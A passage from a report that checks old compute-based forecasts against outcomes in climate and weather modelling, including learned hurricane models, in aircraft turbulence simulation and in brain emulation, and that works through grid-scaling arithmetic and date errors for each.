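| Wehner and colleagues, 2008 | 200-petaflop peak enough for 1,000 simulated days per day | compute error −0.6 to −1.1 |
| Schneider and colleagues, 2017 | global grids fine enough for low clouds in the 2060s | open |
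| Schulthess and colleagues, 2019 | 100 to 250 times too slow | about five times too slow |
| Schmidt, 2022 | kilometre-scale models not standard before about 2080 | open |

### The clouds that a kilometre grid misses

Finer grids have not yet removed the uncertainty about how much the Earth will warm, which was the main reason for wanting them. Climate models predict different amounts of warming largely because they simulate clouds differently, especially the low, flat clouds over cool oceans that reflect sunlight back to space. If warming thins these clouds, the planet warms further.

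A kilometre-scale grid simulates tall storm clouds better. In *Assessing the scales in numerical weather and climate predictions*, Neumann, Düben and colleagues present early results in which high resolution made the simulated convection more accurate. But low clouds are often only a few hundred metres thick, and turbulent eddies tens of metres across maintain them. Tapio Schneider and colleagues argued in 2017 that a global model would need a grid of about ten metres to represent these clouds directly.

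Refining the grid from 1.25 kilometres to ten metres, a factor of 125, multiplies the computation by about two million under the cube rule, or by 240 million if the layers also become finer. If computing power grows tenfold every five years from 2025, a ten-metre model becomes possible between 2056 and 2067, in line with Schneider's date. At the rate Schmidt assumed, tenfold per decade, it becomes possible between 2088 and 2109.

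Until then, a kilometre-scale model still has to estimate low clouds from rules. Measuring how these clouds respond to warming would also require simulating decades of climate, and 74 seconds of computing doesn't test that. It is therefore too early to judge the scientific benefits expected from faster models, although the speed forecasts can already be scored.

### Chaos and the limit of forecasting

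Chaos in the atmosphere also limits weather forecasts, however powerful the computer. A small error in the starting data grows until the forecast is no better than a guess based on the season. Zhou and Toth (2020), in *On the Prospects for Improved Tropical Cyclone Forecasts*, note that this error growth would limit forecasts even with a perfect model, and that the size of the starting error determines how far ahead forecasts can reach.

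For the track of a hurricane, studies have found that small errors double about every 40 hours:

error after t hours = starting error × 2^(t ÷ 40)

Halving the starting error therefore extends a forecast of given accuracy by 40 hours. Extending it by ten days would require a starting error 64 times smaller. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that forecasts are even harder to extend than this, because errors in the smallest motions grow fastest and then spread to larger ones. If so, each refinement adds less time than the one before. If the first adds four days and each later one adds half as much as the one before it, no number of refinements can add more than eight days.

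Meteorologists usually put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at about two weeks, and useful forecasts now reach about ten days. Forecast errors have fallen as weather centres bought faster computers, but the limit means they can't keep falling indefinitely.

Landsea and Cangialosi (2018), two specialists at the US National Hurricane Center, thought that hurricane track forecasts might already have reached the limit of predictability. In *Have We Reached the Limits of Predictability for Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting?*, they reported that the center's average three-day error in the Atlantic had fallen from about 560 kilometres in 1990 to 185 in 2016. Progress had slowed after 2012, however, and five-day errors had stopped falling. Assuming that errors double every 40 hours, they calculated that little room for improvement remained and that forecasts might reach the limit within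 five seasons if the long-term trend continued. They acknowledged that five years of data were too few for a meaningful statistical test.

Forecasts have since improved well past that. Google DeepMind's hurricane model had an average three-day track error of around 100 kilometres between 2023 and 2025. The storms and oceans differ from those in the 2018 study, but the drop in error is too large to dismiss. Meares (2025), in *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones*, reports that Cangialosi, a hurricane specialist who had once written that track prediction might have hit its limits, called the model potentially revolutionary. Cangialosi became a co-author of the paper that describes it.

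### How a learned weather model works

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Nature*, August 2026) describes that model, WeatherNext Cyclones. Its input is the state of the global atmosphere at two moments six hours apart. Each state consists of 84 numbers, such as temperature, wind and humidity at various heights, for every point on a grid with 28-kilometre spacing. A neural network with 180 million adjustable parameters predicts the state six hours after the second. The program feeds each result back in to predict the next state, taking 60 steps in all to make a 15-day forecast.

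Learned weather models save most of the computation by taking long time steps. The stability rule that limits a physics model's time step doesn't apply to a network trained to predict six hours ahead in one step. Such a network covers 15 days in 60 steps, while the 1.25-kilometre version of ICON, a physics model, needs about 130,000.

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, worked in much the same way but gave only one forecast from each starting state. Its training rewarded a low average error, and when a storm might go either way, the safest answer is a blurred average of the two paths. WeatherNext Cyclones instead generates many forecasts, each with a different set of 32 random numbers that slightly alters the network. During training it makes two forecasts, x1 and x2, of every quantity and receives a penalty based on the true value y:

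penalty = ½(|x1 − y| + |x2 − y|) − ½|x1 − x2|

The first part increases the penalty as the forecasts get further from the truth, and the second reduces it when the two forecasts differ. The network does best when its forecasts are as spread out as the real possibilities.

### What a forecast costs

Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) gives a time of less than a minute for one 15-day forecast on a single TPU. The 10-kilometre version of ICON simulates about 800 days per day on 160 chips, so 15 days take 27 minutes, or about 4,300 chip-minutes. The learned model therefore needs less than 1/4,000 of the chip time, a compute error of about +3.6 orders of magnitude for anyone who had planned on using the physics model. The chips differ, and ICON also simulates the ocean, so this figure could easily be off by an order of magnitude.

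Part of the saving comes from the coarser grid. By the cube rule, ICON would need about 200 chip-minutes on a 28-kilometre grid, but a physics model that coarse would forecast hurricanes badly. Google DeepMind's model uses data 100 times coarser than that of traditional hurricane models, and the company writes that scientists do not yet fully understand why it works so well. Specialists had assumed that predicting a hurricane's strength required a fine grid, because the winds depend on processes close to the storm's centre.

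Training takes additional computing power, but only once. GraphCast took about four weeks to train on 32 TPUs, or 1.3 million chip-minutes, roughly as much as 300 of the ICON forecasts above. A weather centre that makes 50 forecasts twice a day would save that much computing in three days by using GraphCast instead of ICON.

Forecasts that take little computing power also make larger ensembles possible. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions or vary in some other way, and the share of them that predict an event gives its probability. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs about 50 forecasts with its physics model. Google DeepMind now runs 1,000, which helps with rare events. Alet and colleagues found that, for someone who would take precautions when the risk reaches one in a thousand, 1,000 forecasts made seven days ahead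 were more useful than 50 made five days ahead.

### The physics behind the training data

The learned models depend on physics models for their data. Alet and colleagues trained on 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF made it by running a physics model through the period and repeatedly correcting it with observations. The physics model filled in the places and heights where nobody took measurements. A learned model could not have got that missing data from raw records, and AlphaFold 2 similarly could not have worked without the Protein Data Bank.

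Every new forecast also starts from a physics-based analysis of the current weather, which arrives about six and a half hours after the observations. Alet and colleagues list working directly from raw observations as future work.

Models trained only on reanalysis predict hurricanes that are too weak, because the reanalysis's 28-kilometre grid smooths out the strongest winds. ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, had this problem. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, calls its strength forecasts for the previous season "absolutely atrocious" and worse than a simple guess from past averages. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a correction that cut the error by a factor of three in tests on the 2025 season. Corrected forecasts of Hurricane Fausto in July 2026 closely followed its real strength, while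 uncorrected ones stayed well below it.

Alet and colleagues solved the problem by also training on an archive of nearly 5,000 observed storms. The archive takes up only about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes of reanalysis, but it supplied information that the grid had lost and that more computing power could not have recovered.

### The doubts of 2021 and the results of 2026

In 2021, Martin Schultz and colleagues asked in *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* whether deep learning could completely replace physics models. They thought it "not inconceivable" that physics models would one day become obsolete, but only after a number of fundamental breakthroughs. They gave no date or amount of computing power, so their forecast can't be scored precisely.

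A learned model beat ECMWF's main physics model on hurricane tracks within two years. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* introduced Pangu-Weather, whose five-day track forecasts for 88 storms in 2018 were off by an average of 196 kilometres, against 272 for the physics model. For storms in 2023 and 2024, Alet and colleagues report errors of 230 kilometres for WeatherNext Cyclones and 370 for ECMWF's physics ensemble. The newer model's error is larger than Pangu-Weather's because it was tested on different storms and with forecasts that were already six hours old, as they are when forecasters use them in practice.

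The improvement equals about 30 hours of extra warning. If errors double every 40 hours, 30 hours corresponds to an error 41% smaller, close to the measured 38%. Both models start from ECMWF's analysis, so better observations can't explain the gain. The physics ensemble was probably losing that much accuracy through its own errors. If so, the slowdown that Landsea and Cangialosi saw was due to the limits of the models of the time, not to chaos.

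The learned model also predicted wind speed three days ahead more accurately than HAFS, the US government's high-resolution hurricane model. Wind speed is a harder test than the storm's track, because HAFS was built to predict wind speed.

Google DeepMind's staff wrote much of the *Nature* paper, so it is important to have independent tests. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau and Renard (2026) found that DeepMind's method forecast storm locations better than the European physics ensemble for 90% of the storms they evaluated in 2025. They also found weaknesses in its forecasts of storm strength and in the spread of its ensemble.

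The National Hurricane Center's own record supports the same conclusion. Lowry reports that up to 6 September 2026, Google DeepMind's five-day track forecasts had errors as much as 30% lower than the center's official forecasts. Its forecasts of storm strength only matched the center's, and a method that blends several models and corrects their biases did better than both. The figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center and a co-author of the *Nature* paper, so this comparison is less independent than the one by Chalumeau and Renard.

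In October, Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models first predicted that it would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. A single storm is weak evidence, but this result is consistent with the averages.

Physics models still contribute to the official forecast. When Alet and colleagues added their model to the blends the center uses, it reduced track error by 28% on average but strength error by only 6%. At long range, the existing blend predicted strength better than the learned model alone. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown of the center warns that individual models can change their predictions wildly from one run to the next. Specialists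 decide which to trust, using aircraft and satellite data on the storm's current structure.

Schultz and colleagues had asked about replacing both the forecast model and the system that prepares its starting data. Learned models have overtaken physics models at forecasting, much sooner than the call for fundamental breakthroughs implied. They have not yet overtaken them at preparing the starting data.

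Learned models are also much less useful for the climate questions that kilometre-scale models were meant to answer. Forecasters can check a 15-day forecast after 15 days, and they have decades of weather records to train models on. Nobody has observations of the climate of 2100, so a model trained on the past has no examples of how low clouds behave in a much warmer world.

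## Airflow and turbulence: small scales that raised the cost

The air around an aircraft obeys the same laws of motion as the weather, but simulating it takes a much finer grid. Slow air slides over a surface in smooth layers. Faster air tumbles into eddies, which split into smaller ones until viscosity, the air's internal friction, turns their motion into heat. This tumbling is turbulence, and the range of eddy sizes depends on the Reynolds number (Re):

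Re = speed × length ÷ kinematic viscosity

For a wing, the length used in the Reynolds number is usually the chord, the distance from the front edge to the back. An airliner's wing in flight has a Reynolds number of about 70 million. Models in wind tunnels usually reach only a few million.

### Three levels of simulation

The simplest method solves equations for the average flow and estimates the effect of all the eddies with a turbulence model, a set of formulas fitted to experiments. Large-eddy simulation computes the big eddies and models only those too small for the grid. Direct numerical simulation computes every eddy, so it needs no turbulence model.

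Averaged equations work well where the air follows the surface but are much less reliable where it separates, as it does over a stalled wing or behind landing gear. Spalart (2012) used the example of a cylinder in a stream of air, with a measured drag coefficient of 1.15 to 1.25. A steady averaged calculation gave 0.78, and an unsteady one in two dimensions gave 1.73. Detached-eddy simulation, a hybrid that uses averaged equations near the surface and computes the large eddies behind the body, gave 1.26. An unsteady averaged calculation in three dimensions did as well, at 1.24, so some of the improvement came from adding the third dimension.

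The air touching a wing moves with it, and across a thin boundary layer the air's speed relative to the wing rises to that of the surrounding flow. Eddies in this layer get smaller closer to the surface. A wall-resolved large-eddy simulation computes them all the way to the surface, while a wall-modelled one uses a formula for the part of the layer nearest the surface. The formula is typically the law of the wall, which relates the air's speed to its distance from the surface.

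### Computers against wind tunnels

In 1975 Dean Chapman, Hans Mark and Melvin Pirtle of NASA's Ames Research Center forecast that computers would take over much of the work done in wind tunnels. They had a stake in this forecast because Ames was seeking large computers for that purpose. In a 1979 lecture, Chapman estimated the grids these simulations would need and predicted breakthroughs through the 1990s.

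According to Kraft (2010), in *After 40 Years Why Hasn't the Computer Replaced the Wind Tunnel?*, computing had exceeded many of Chapman's projections. Yet the average number of wind tunnel hours spent on developing an aircraft had kept growing for 30 years, even though tunnels had become at least four times as efficient. One reason was that computerised flight controls need more measurements of each design. Kraft, who worked at a US Air Force test centre, also estimated that eliminating tunnels could save a fraction of a percent of a programme's cost.

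NASA asked outside experts the same question in 2009. *Role of Computational Fluid Dynamics and Wind Tunnels in Aeronautics R&D* (Malik and Bushnell, 2012) reports that at cruise, where little air separates from the wing, designers used tunnels only for final checks. Tunnels remained an important part of design for other flight conditions. NASA's Langley centre had closed 22 tunnels since 1980, partly because simulation had improved, but also because maintenance costs had risen, fewer aircraft were in development, and NASA had begun charging projects for tunnel time.

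In 2026 engineers still rely on wind tunnels to study flight near stall and to provide measurements for checking simulations. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025), a summary of a NASA workshop, mentions years of further tests planned for one standard aircraft model. Simulations have replaced much of the wind-tunnel testing for cruise, as forecast in 1975, but much less of it for other flight conditions.

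### How the grid grows

For turbulence away from a surface, the ratio of the largest eddy size to the smallest grows as Re^(3/4), where Re is the Reynolds number. The grid must cover that range in three directions, so the number of points grows as Re^(9/4). Finer cells also need shorter time steps, which adds another factor of Re^(3/4). The total number of operations therefore grows as Re^3, so doubling the Reynolds number multiplies it by eight.

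Near a wing, the smallest eddies depend on friction at the surface. Their size scales with a viscous length:

number of viscous lengths along the chord = Re × √(friction coefficient ÷ 2)

On an airliner's wing with a six-metre chord, one viscous length is about 0.003 millimetres. The friction coefficient falls slowly with the Reynolds number, roughly as Re^(−1/7). A wall-resolved grid must cover the surface in two directions, so its number of points grows as Re^2 × Re^(−1/7), or Re^1.86. Chapman's friction law used an exponent of −1/5 instead of −1/7, which gives Re^1.8.

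Haecheon Choi and Parviz Moin revised Chapman's estimates in 2012. For direct simulation, they assumed the same fine spacing through the whole boundary layer. The layer's thickness, measured in viscous lengths, grows as Re^(11/14), so the number of points grows as Re^2.64. In *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation* (2020), Yang and Griffin let the cells grow with distance from the surface, as the eddies do, which lowered the exponent to 2.05.

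Wall-modelled simulation can use cells that are a fixed fraction of the boundary layer's thickness. Under Chapman's law for that thickness, the number of points grows only as Re^0.4, where Re is the Reynolds number. But Rezaieravesh, Liefvendahl and Fureby explain that he used the average thickness over the surface. The layer is thinnest near the front of the wing, where most of the cells have to go. Using the local thickness, Choi and Moin found that the number grows in direct proportion to Re.

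### From a model to an airliner

Lecture slides from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, compare a model aircraft at a Reynolds number of 1.4 million with a full-size airliner at 70 million, a 50-fold increase. The exponents for total operations show how much more computation the airliner needs. The last column assumes that computing power grows tenfold every five years.

| Method | Estimate | Operations grow as | Increase for 50 times the Reynolds number (orders of magnitude) | Years of hardware growth |
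|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-modelled | Chapman | Re^0.53 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Wall-modelled | Choi and Moin | Re^1.33 | 2.3 | 11 |
| Wall-modelled | Yang and Griffin | Re^1.14 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Wall-resolved | Chapman | Re^2.4 | 4.1 | 20 |
| Wall-resolved | Choi and Moin | Re^2.48 | 4.2 | 21 |
| Wall-resolved | Yang and Griffin | Re^2.72 | 4.6 | 23 |
| Direct | Choi and Moin | Re^3.52 | 6.0 | 30 |
| Direct | Yang and Griffin | Re^2.91 | 4.9 | 25 |

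Neither Chapman nor Choi and Moin formally counted time steps, so Yang and Griffin estimated the count with a rule of thumb, the cube root of the number of grid points.

Yang and Griffin's wall-modelled exponent of 1.14 mixes two assumptions about where the turbulent layer starts. Their grid count uses a fixed Reynolds number, while their time-step count uses a fixed fraction of the chord. Using the first assumption for both counts gives an exponent of 2, and using the second gives 0.43. For the 50-fold increase in Reynolds number, the resulting computing requirements differ by 2.7 orders of magnitude, or 13 years of hardware growth.

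Yang and Griffin's formulas imply that, at a Reynolds number of 70 million, a wing nine times as long as its chord, counted on both surfaces, needs about 14 billion grid points with a wall model, about 800 billion with the wall resolved, and 35 trillion for direct simulation. Modelling the wall instead of resolving it saves 1.7 orders of magnitude in grid points alone, equivalent to nearly nine years of growth in computing power.

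Estimates of the grid points needed for direct simulation of a full-size aircraft or its wing range from 3.5 × 10^13 to 10^20. Spalart gave 10^16 for an aircraft in 2000, and the KTH slides give 10^17. Spalart's 2012 slides show 10^20 for a Boeing wing but keep his earlier forecast date of 2080. At his original rate of growth in computing power, 10,000 times as many points would have delayed that date by 29 years, even with no extra time steps. Yang and Griffin's estimate of 3.5 × 10^13 is for the wing alone, but adding a fuselage and tail would hardly increase it tenfold. Much of the saving they calculated has also not been achieved in practice, because most direct simulations still use the same spacing along the surface at every height.

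### Scoring Spalart's dates

Spalart's table from 2000 can be checked against today's machines, even for simulations nobody has run. The last column below estimates each simulation's running time on the LineShine supercomputer, assuming a thousand operations per grid point per time step and 1% of the machine's Linpack speed, which is about the speed it reaches on HPCG.

| Method | Points | Steps | Forecast year | Time on LineShine |
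|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detached-eddy simulation | 10^8 | 10^4 | 2000 | under a second |
| Large-eddy simulation, wall modelled | 10^11.5 | 10^6.7 | 2045 | 20 hours |
| Large-eddy simulation, wall resolved | 10^15 | 10^7.3 | 2070 | 29 years |
| Direct simulation | 10^16 | 10^7.7 | 2080 | 720 years |

By this count, the hardware for his wall-modelled simulation is available about two decades earlier than he forecast. Computing power grew faster than he assumed, but his starting point was also low. At peak speed, ASCI White could perform his baseline of 10^15 operations in under two minutes. A week's run at 5% of peak would have performed nearly 400 times as many, a difference that would by itself take 18 years to cover at his growth rate. Real programs may need more than a thousand operations per point, which would shorten the two-decade lead.

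Direct simulation would need a machine about 9,000 times as fast as LineShine to finish in a month. If speed grows tenfold every five years, that machine will arrive in about 2046. If speed grows only as fast as the record has since 2022, it will arrive in about 2077, close to Spalart's date.

The largest direct simulations have been of much simpler flows. On Frontier, a team led by P. K. Yeung of Georgia Tech simulated turbulence in a box with 32,768 points along each side. That is 35 trillion points, as many as Yang and Griffin's formula gives for the airliner wing. But the box has no walls, and by the same formula the wing would need about 1.1 million time steps just for the air to cross it once.

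Flow along a channel between two flat walls is a closer comparison to flow over a wing. Researchers measure its difficulty by the number of viscous lengths from the wall to the middle. The largest simulations reached 590 in 1999 and about 5,200 by 2015. The boundary layer on an airliner's wing has an equivalent figure of about 28,000 and covers a far larger area. Spalart was once praised for simulating "a milli-second over a postage stamp", and he called the praise dubious.

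### Whole aircraft with a modelled wall

Around 2020, a Stanford University team used wall-modelled simulation on a standard aircraft model from JAXA, Japan's space agency. Aerospace America, the magazine of the American aerospace engineers' institute, reported that the simulated maximum lift agreed well with the measured value. Maximum lift is the most lift a wing can produce before it stalls, and it determines how slowly an airliner can fly when landing.

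That result came 25 years before Spalart's date, but his forecast was for a harder target, an airliner at its full Reynolds number. By Yang and Griffin's formula, a wing at a Reynolds number of two million needs only about a fiftieth as many grid points as one at 70 million. The date error of +25 therefore applies only to a wind-tunnel model, and the original forecast remains open.

NASA wants simulations to predict maximum lift as accurately as the flight tests used to certify an airliner. Its research has aimed for an error within 5%. Delegates to the 2025 workshop agreed that wall-modelled simulation had made significant progress, but nobody had shown that it could predict the lift of a design not already used to check the programs. It often did worse than averaged equations at low angles of attack. The methods also had trouble predicting where smooth flow turns turbulent and where air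 separates from the wing flaps. Users still needed expertise to build a good grid.

Coleman and colleagues add that much of the recent progress came from teams working together on the same aircraft for a year. The teams' results were therefore neither very independent nor truly blind, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

The plan behind this work is CFD Vision 2030, a 2014 NASA study of computational fluid dynamics. *Turbulence Prediction in Aerospace CFD* (Spalart and Strelets, 2019) lists some of its milestones, including better models for the averaged equations by 2018 and a hybrid simulation of high lift at flight Reynolds numbers by 2020. A later review, described in Aerospace America, found many of the original milestones behind schedule. It postponed a demonstration on an exascale machine by a year and some work on design optimisation by two.

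According to Aerospace America, the plan's committee reported more progress in 2025 on a challenge to use airflow simulation directly in large sets of simulated flights before 2030. This would replace tables of aerodynamic data prepared in advance. For high lift, though, the 2025 workshop concluded that simulation could answer specific questions about real aircraft but was not ready as a general design tool.

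### Hidden complexity or a shortcut

The wall region was a modest source of hidden complexity in Chapman's forecast. He knew that eddies near the surface needed a finer grid, and his estimate for resolving them has held up well. He erred in the wall-modelled case by using an average thickness for the boundary layer. Under Choi and Moin's thickness law, this makes his grid for an airliner's wing about 13 times too small. If the number of time steps stays the same, the compute error is −1.1, which less than six years of hardware growth would make up.

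Turbulence prediction was delayed much longer than that. Chapman had hoped it would arrive in the 1990s, but whole-aircraft simulations only began to match measured maximum lift around 2020. The rest of the delay must have other causes. The experts NASA consulted in 2009 named two: too little computing power to test many designs quickly, and no adequate model for separated flow. Malik and Bushnell concluded that another 20 years of Moore's law could let computers largely replace wind tunnels near the edges of the flight envelope, if someone found an accurate turbulence model. Their report's forecast of growth in computer speed was too high: at least eight orders of magnitude in 25 to 30 years, or tenfold in less than four years. Since 2008, each tenfold gain has taken more than five years.

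Modelling the flow near a wall, instead of resolving it, cuts the number of operations in Spalart's table by 4.1 orders of magnitude and makes the forecast date 25 years earlier. Compared with direct simulation, it cuts operations by 5.5 orders of magnitude and makes the date 35 years earlier. Neither improvement depends on an invention made after the forecast, because researchers had used wall models in the 1970s and Spalart's table has a separate row for the method.

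Wall-modelled simulation is still a large shortcut compared with direct simulation of an airliner. But it also changes the target, because it keeps formulas fitted to experiments in the region where friction acts on the wing. That may be good enough for an engineer who wants maximum lift within 5%, but it is a problem for a physicist who wants to know how turbulence behaves at the surface, because the formulas build in assumptions about that behaviour. This report therefore doesn't use it to score the direct-simulation forecast, just as it doesn't count AlphaFold 2 as a simulation of how a protein folds.

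### Learned turbulence models

A neural network could supply the missing formulas, and researchers have tried this for years. In 2019 Xiang Yang, who later wrote the grid estimates with Griffin, published a wall model based on a neural network with physical laws built in. Coleman and colleagues nevertheless list machine learning among emerging technologies, separately from the methods that had improved predictions of maximum lift. Some delegates were wary of machine learning's lack of mathematical rigour, and the field had few people with the necessary expertise.

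Training data are also scarce. Learned weather models had 40 years of global records, while the detailed simulations of NASA's standard high-lift aircraft covered only a few configurations at a handful of flight conditions. A network trained on those simulations would have had very little information about how a new wing might behave. Delegates saw more immediate uses for machine learning in setting up grids and searching large collections of finished simulations.

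Demand for AI has already affected airflow simulation by changing the hardware it runs on. Chipmakers now design mainly for AI, and future processors may handle 64-bit arithmetic poorly. Coleman and colleagues report that the field needs to prepare by writing programs that mix high and low precision.

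## Brains and cells: when computing power was not what was missing

Aircraft engineers know the equations of airflow and are waiting for machines fast enough to solve them. Brain modellers also have equations for nerve cells, but these include numbers, such as the strength of each connection, that nobody has measured for most cells. So even a correct forecast of the computing power needed to simulate a brain can give the wrong date for the simulation.

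### What a brain simulation computes

A neuron receives signals through contacts called synapses. Each signal slightly changes the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a brief pulse, or spike, which travels on to other neurons. The simplest common model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, treats the whole cell as a point with a single voltage u:

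τ × du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R × I

I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage, u, leaks back to its resting value, u_rest. When u crosses the threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that this takes 4 to 40 operations per neuron for each millisecond of simulated time.

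The Hodgkin-Huxley model of 1952, based on experiments on a squid's nerve fibre, also calculates how channels in the membrane open and close and how much sodium and potassium flow through them. It takes from a few hundred to more than a thousand operations per millisecond. A branching-neuron model divides each cell into compartments, each with its own voltage and channels, so the work grows with the number of compartments. Modellers can simulate finer detail, down to chemical reactions, single molecules or atoms. Atom-level simulations of an ion channel cover a few microseconds at most, but channels often take milliseconds or longer to open or close.

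The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Simulating each one as a point, at 40 operations per millisecond, takes 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, at 1,000 operations per millisecond each, take 8.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and giving each one 100 compartments raises that to 8.6 × 10^18. Synapses add to this. Estimates of their number range from 10^14 to 10^15, and updating 10^15 synapses every millisecond means 10^18 updates a second. But neurons fire only a few times a second on average, so a program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives makes hundreds of times fewer updates.

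### The roadmap's table

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned this range into dates. They defined an emulation as a software model that reproduces a brain's internal workings faithfully enough to behave essentially like the original. They didn't know how much detail that would take, so for each level of detail they estimated the computing power required and the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy it. They gave two sets of dates, one assuming that computing power per dollar would grow tenfold every 3.7 years, based on supercomputers, and the other every 6.4 years, based on ordinary computers.

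| Level of detail | Required FLOP/s | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spiking point neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Branching neurons | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Small molecules in each compartment | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| Proteins as well | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| Every molecule separately | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

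The figure for point neurons seems to contain an arithmetic error. It is based on 10^15 connections, with ten operations per connection at each step and 1,000 steps per second, which multiply to 10^19 operations per second. Correcting the figure would delay the forecast date by four to six years.

For a billion-dollar project, the roadmap subtracts 11 years from the dates in its first, optimistic column and 19 from those in its second, cautious one. That puts a billion-dollar exaflop machine in 2008 or 2023. Frontier reached an exaflop in 2022 and cost about $600 million, so the optimistic date was 14 years too early and the cautious date one year too late. The optimistic column starts from the wrong price, a million dollars for a petaflop in 2008. Roadrunner, the machine it cites, cost about $100 million.

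Sandberg and Bostrom also wrote that computers in 2008 were already powerful enough to simulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies using models of branching neurons. The first model built from a fruit fly's complete wiring map appeared 16 years later, in 2024, and used simpler point neurons. This gap is consistent with the roadmap, which gave only the earliest possible dates and treated scanning as a separate problem. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, later combined computing, scanning, neuroscience and funding in one simulation. It gave a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if emulation is feasible at all. The technology that caused the delay varied between scenarios, but computing was more likely to be the obstacle when emulation arrived late. Computing power could therefore still run short if emulation turns out to need molecular detail,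 even though hardware is plentiful today.

### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, launched the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build a detailed simulation of brain tissue on an IBM Blue Gene computer. *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008) quotes him as saying, "In ten years, this computer will be talking to us." In July 2009 he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that his team could simulate a human brain within ten years and would then send a hologram to speak at TED. Ten years after the talk, Orbiter (2019) concluded, "He did not succeed."

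By 2011 Markram had moved the date. insideHPC's *Digital Brain by 2023?* (2011) reports that he thought a simulation of the brain down to the cellular level might be possible by 2023, on a machine of about one exaflop. A machine that fast arrived in 2022, but nobody had simulated the brain at that level by 2023.

The Blue Brain model published in 2024 covers 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. A human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons. The project had no wiring map to copy, so its software generated a circuit that resembles rat cortex statistically but does not match the wiring of any actual rat. The software placed 60 types of cell at measured densities, connected them where their branches came close, and removed connections until the number of synapses matched experiments.

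The model reproduced some experimental results, including the cortex's response to whisker movements and the effect of switching off selected neurons. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that wiring like the model's is only one of many possible versions. Different combinations of cell and synapse properties can also produce similar activity, so a match with recordings doesn't prove that the model works the way the tissue does.

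In 2013 the European Union made Markram's next venture, the Human Brain Project, one of its flagship research programmes. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter protesting against the project's narrow aims and its management. After a review, Markram lost control of it, and its new leaders dropped the goal of simulating a whole human brain.

The project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It delivered a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared platform for data and software called EBRAINS, and two computers with brain-inspired chips. Its researchers also built models of individual patients' brains, and a clinical trial in France was testing whether these could help surgeons plan epilepsy operations. Neuroscientists use several of these results, but counting them as success would be target drift, because they answer different questions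 from the one Markram posed in 2009.

| Forecast | Target | Forecast year | Outcome | Date error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markram, 2008 | Blue Brain's computer talks | 2018 | not reached | below −8 |
| Markram, 2009 | A simulated human brain | 2019 | not reached | below −7 |
| Modha, 2009 | Basic elements of a human brain, in real time | 2019 | neuron count reached, but not real time, by 2025 | below −6 |
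| Markram, 2011 | A human brain at the cellular level | 2023 | not reached | below −3 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cautious column | An exaflop for $1 billion | 2023 | 2022 | +1 |

### A cortex the size of a cat's

Dharmendra Modha led a rival effort at IBM, which aimed to design new kinds of chip. In November 2009 he announced major progress in simulating the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. IBM's press release, quoted in IEET's *IBM Moves Closer to Creating Computer Based on Insights from the Brain*, described a near real-time simulation that exceeded "the scale of a cat cortex", with a billion spiking neurons and 10 trillion synapses. It ran on a Blue Gene computer at Livermore with 147,456 processors.

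The work won a Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing. The prize comments that Modha posted praised it as the first simulation at that scale, more than ten times larger than any before it. That claim about size was correct, but IEET pointed out that matching the scale and number of connections of a cat's cortex is different from simulating a cat's brain. Markram called the announcement a hoax. Modha's team could not have copied a cat's wiring because nobody had mapped it, and the simulation did not control a body whose behaviour could be compared with a cat's.

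Modha next predicted that the largest supercomputer would simulate the basic elements of a human brain in real time by 2019, Scientific American reported. In 2012 his team simulated 530 billion neurons, more than a human brain has, but the program ran about 1,500 times slower than real time. He later told Quartz that a computer with the intricacy and power of a human brain was probably still decades away.

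### More neurons, less evidence

The fruit fly's wiring map came from FlyWire, a project in which people spent about 33 person-years correcting a computer's tracing of the neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to simulate more than 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. An ordinary computer can supply the roughly 5 × 10^9 FLOP/s needed to simulate that many point neurons, not counting the synapses.

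The Shiu team adjusted only one number, the strength of each synapse, which they assumed was the same everywhere. They set it so that activating the fly's sugar sensors at 100 spikes a second drove a feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum. They then switched simulated neurons on and off and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model was right in 91% of 164 cases and correctly predicted that one group of taste neurons suppresses feeding.

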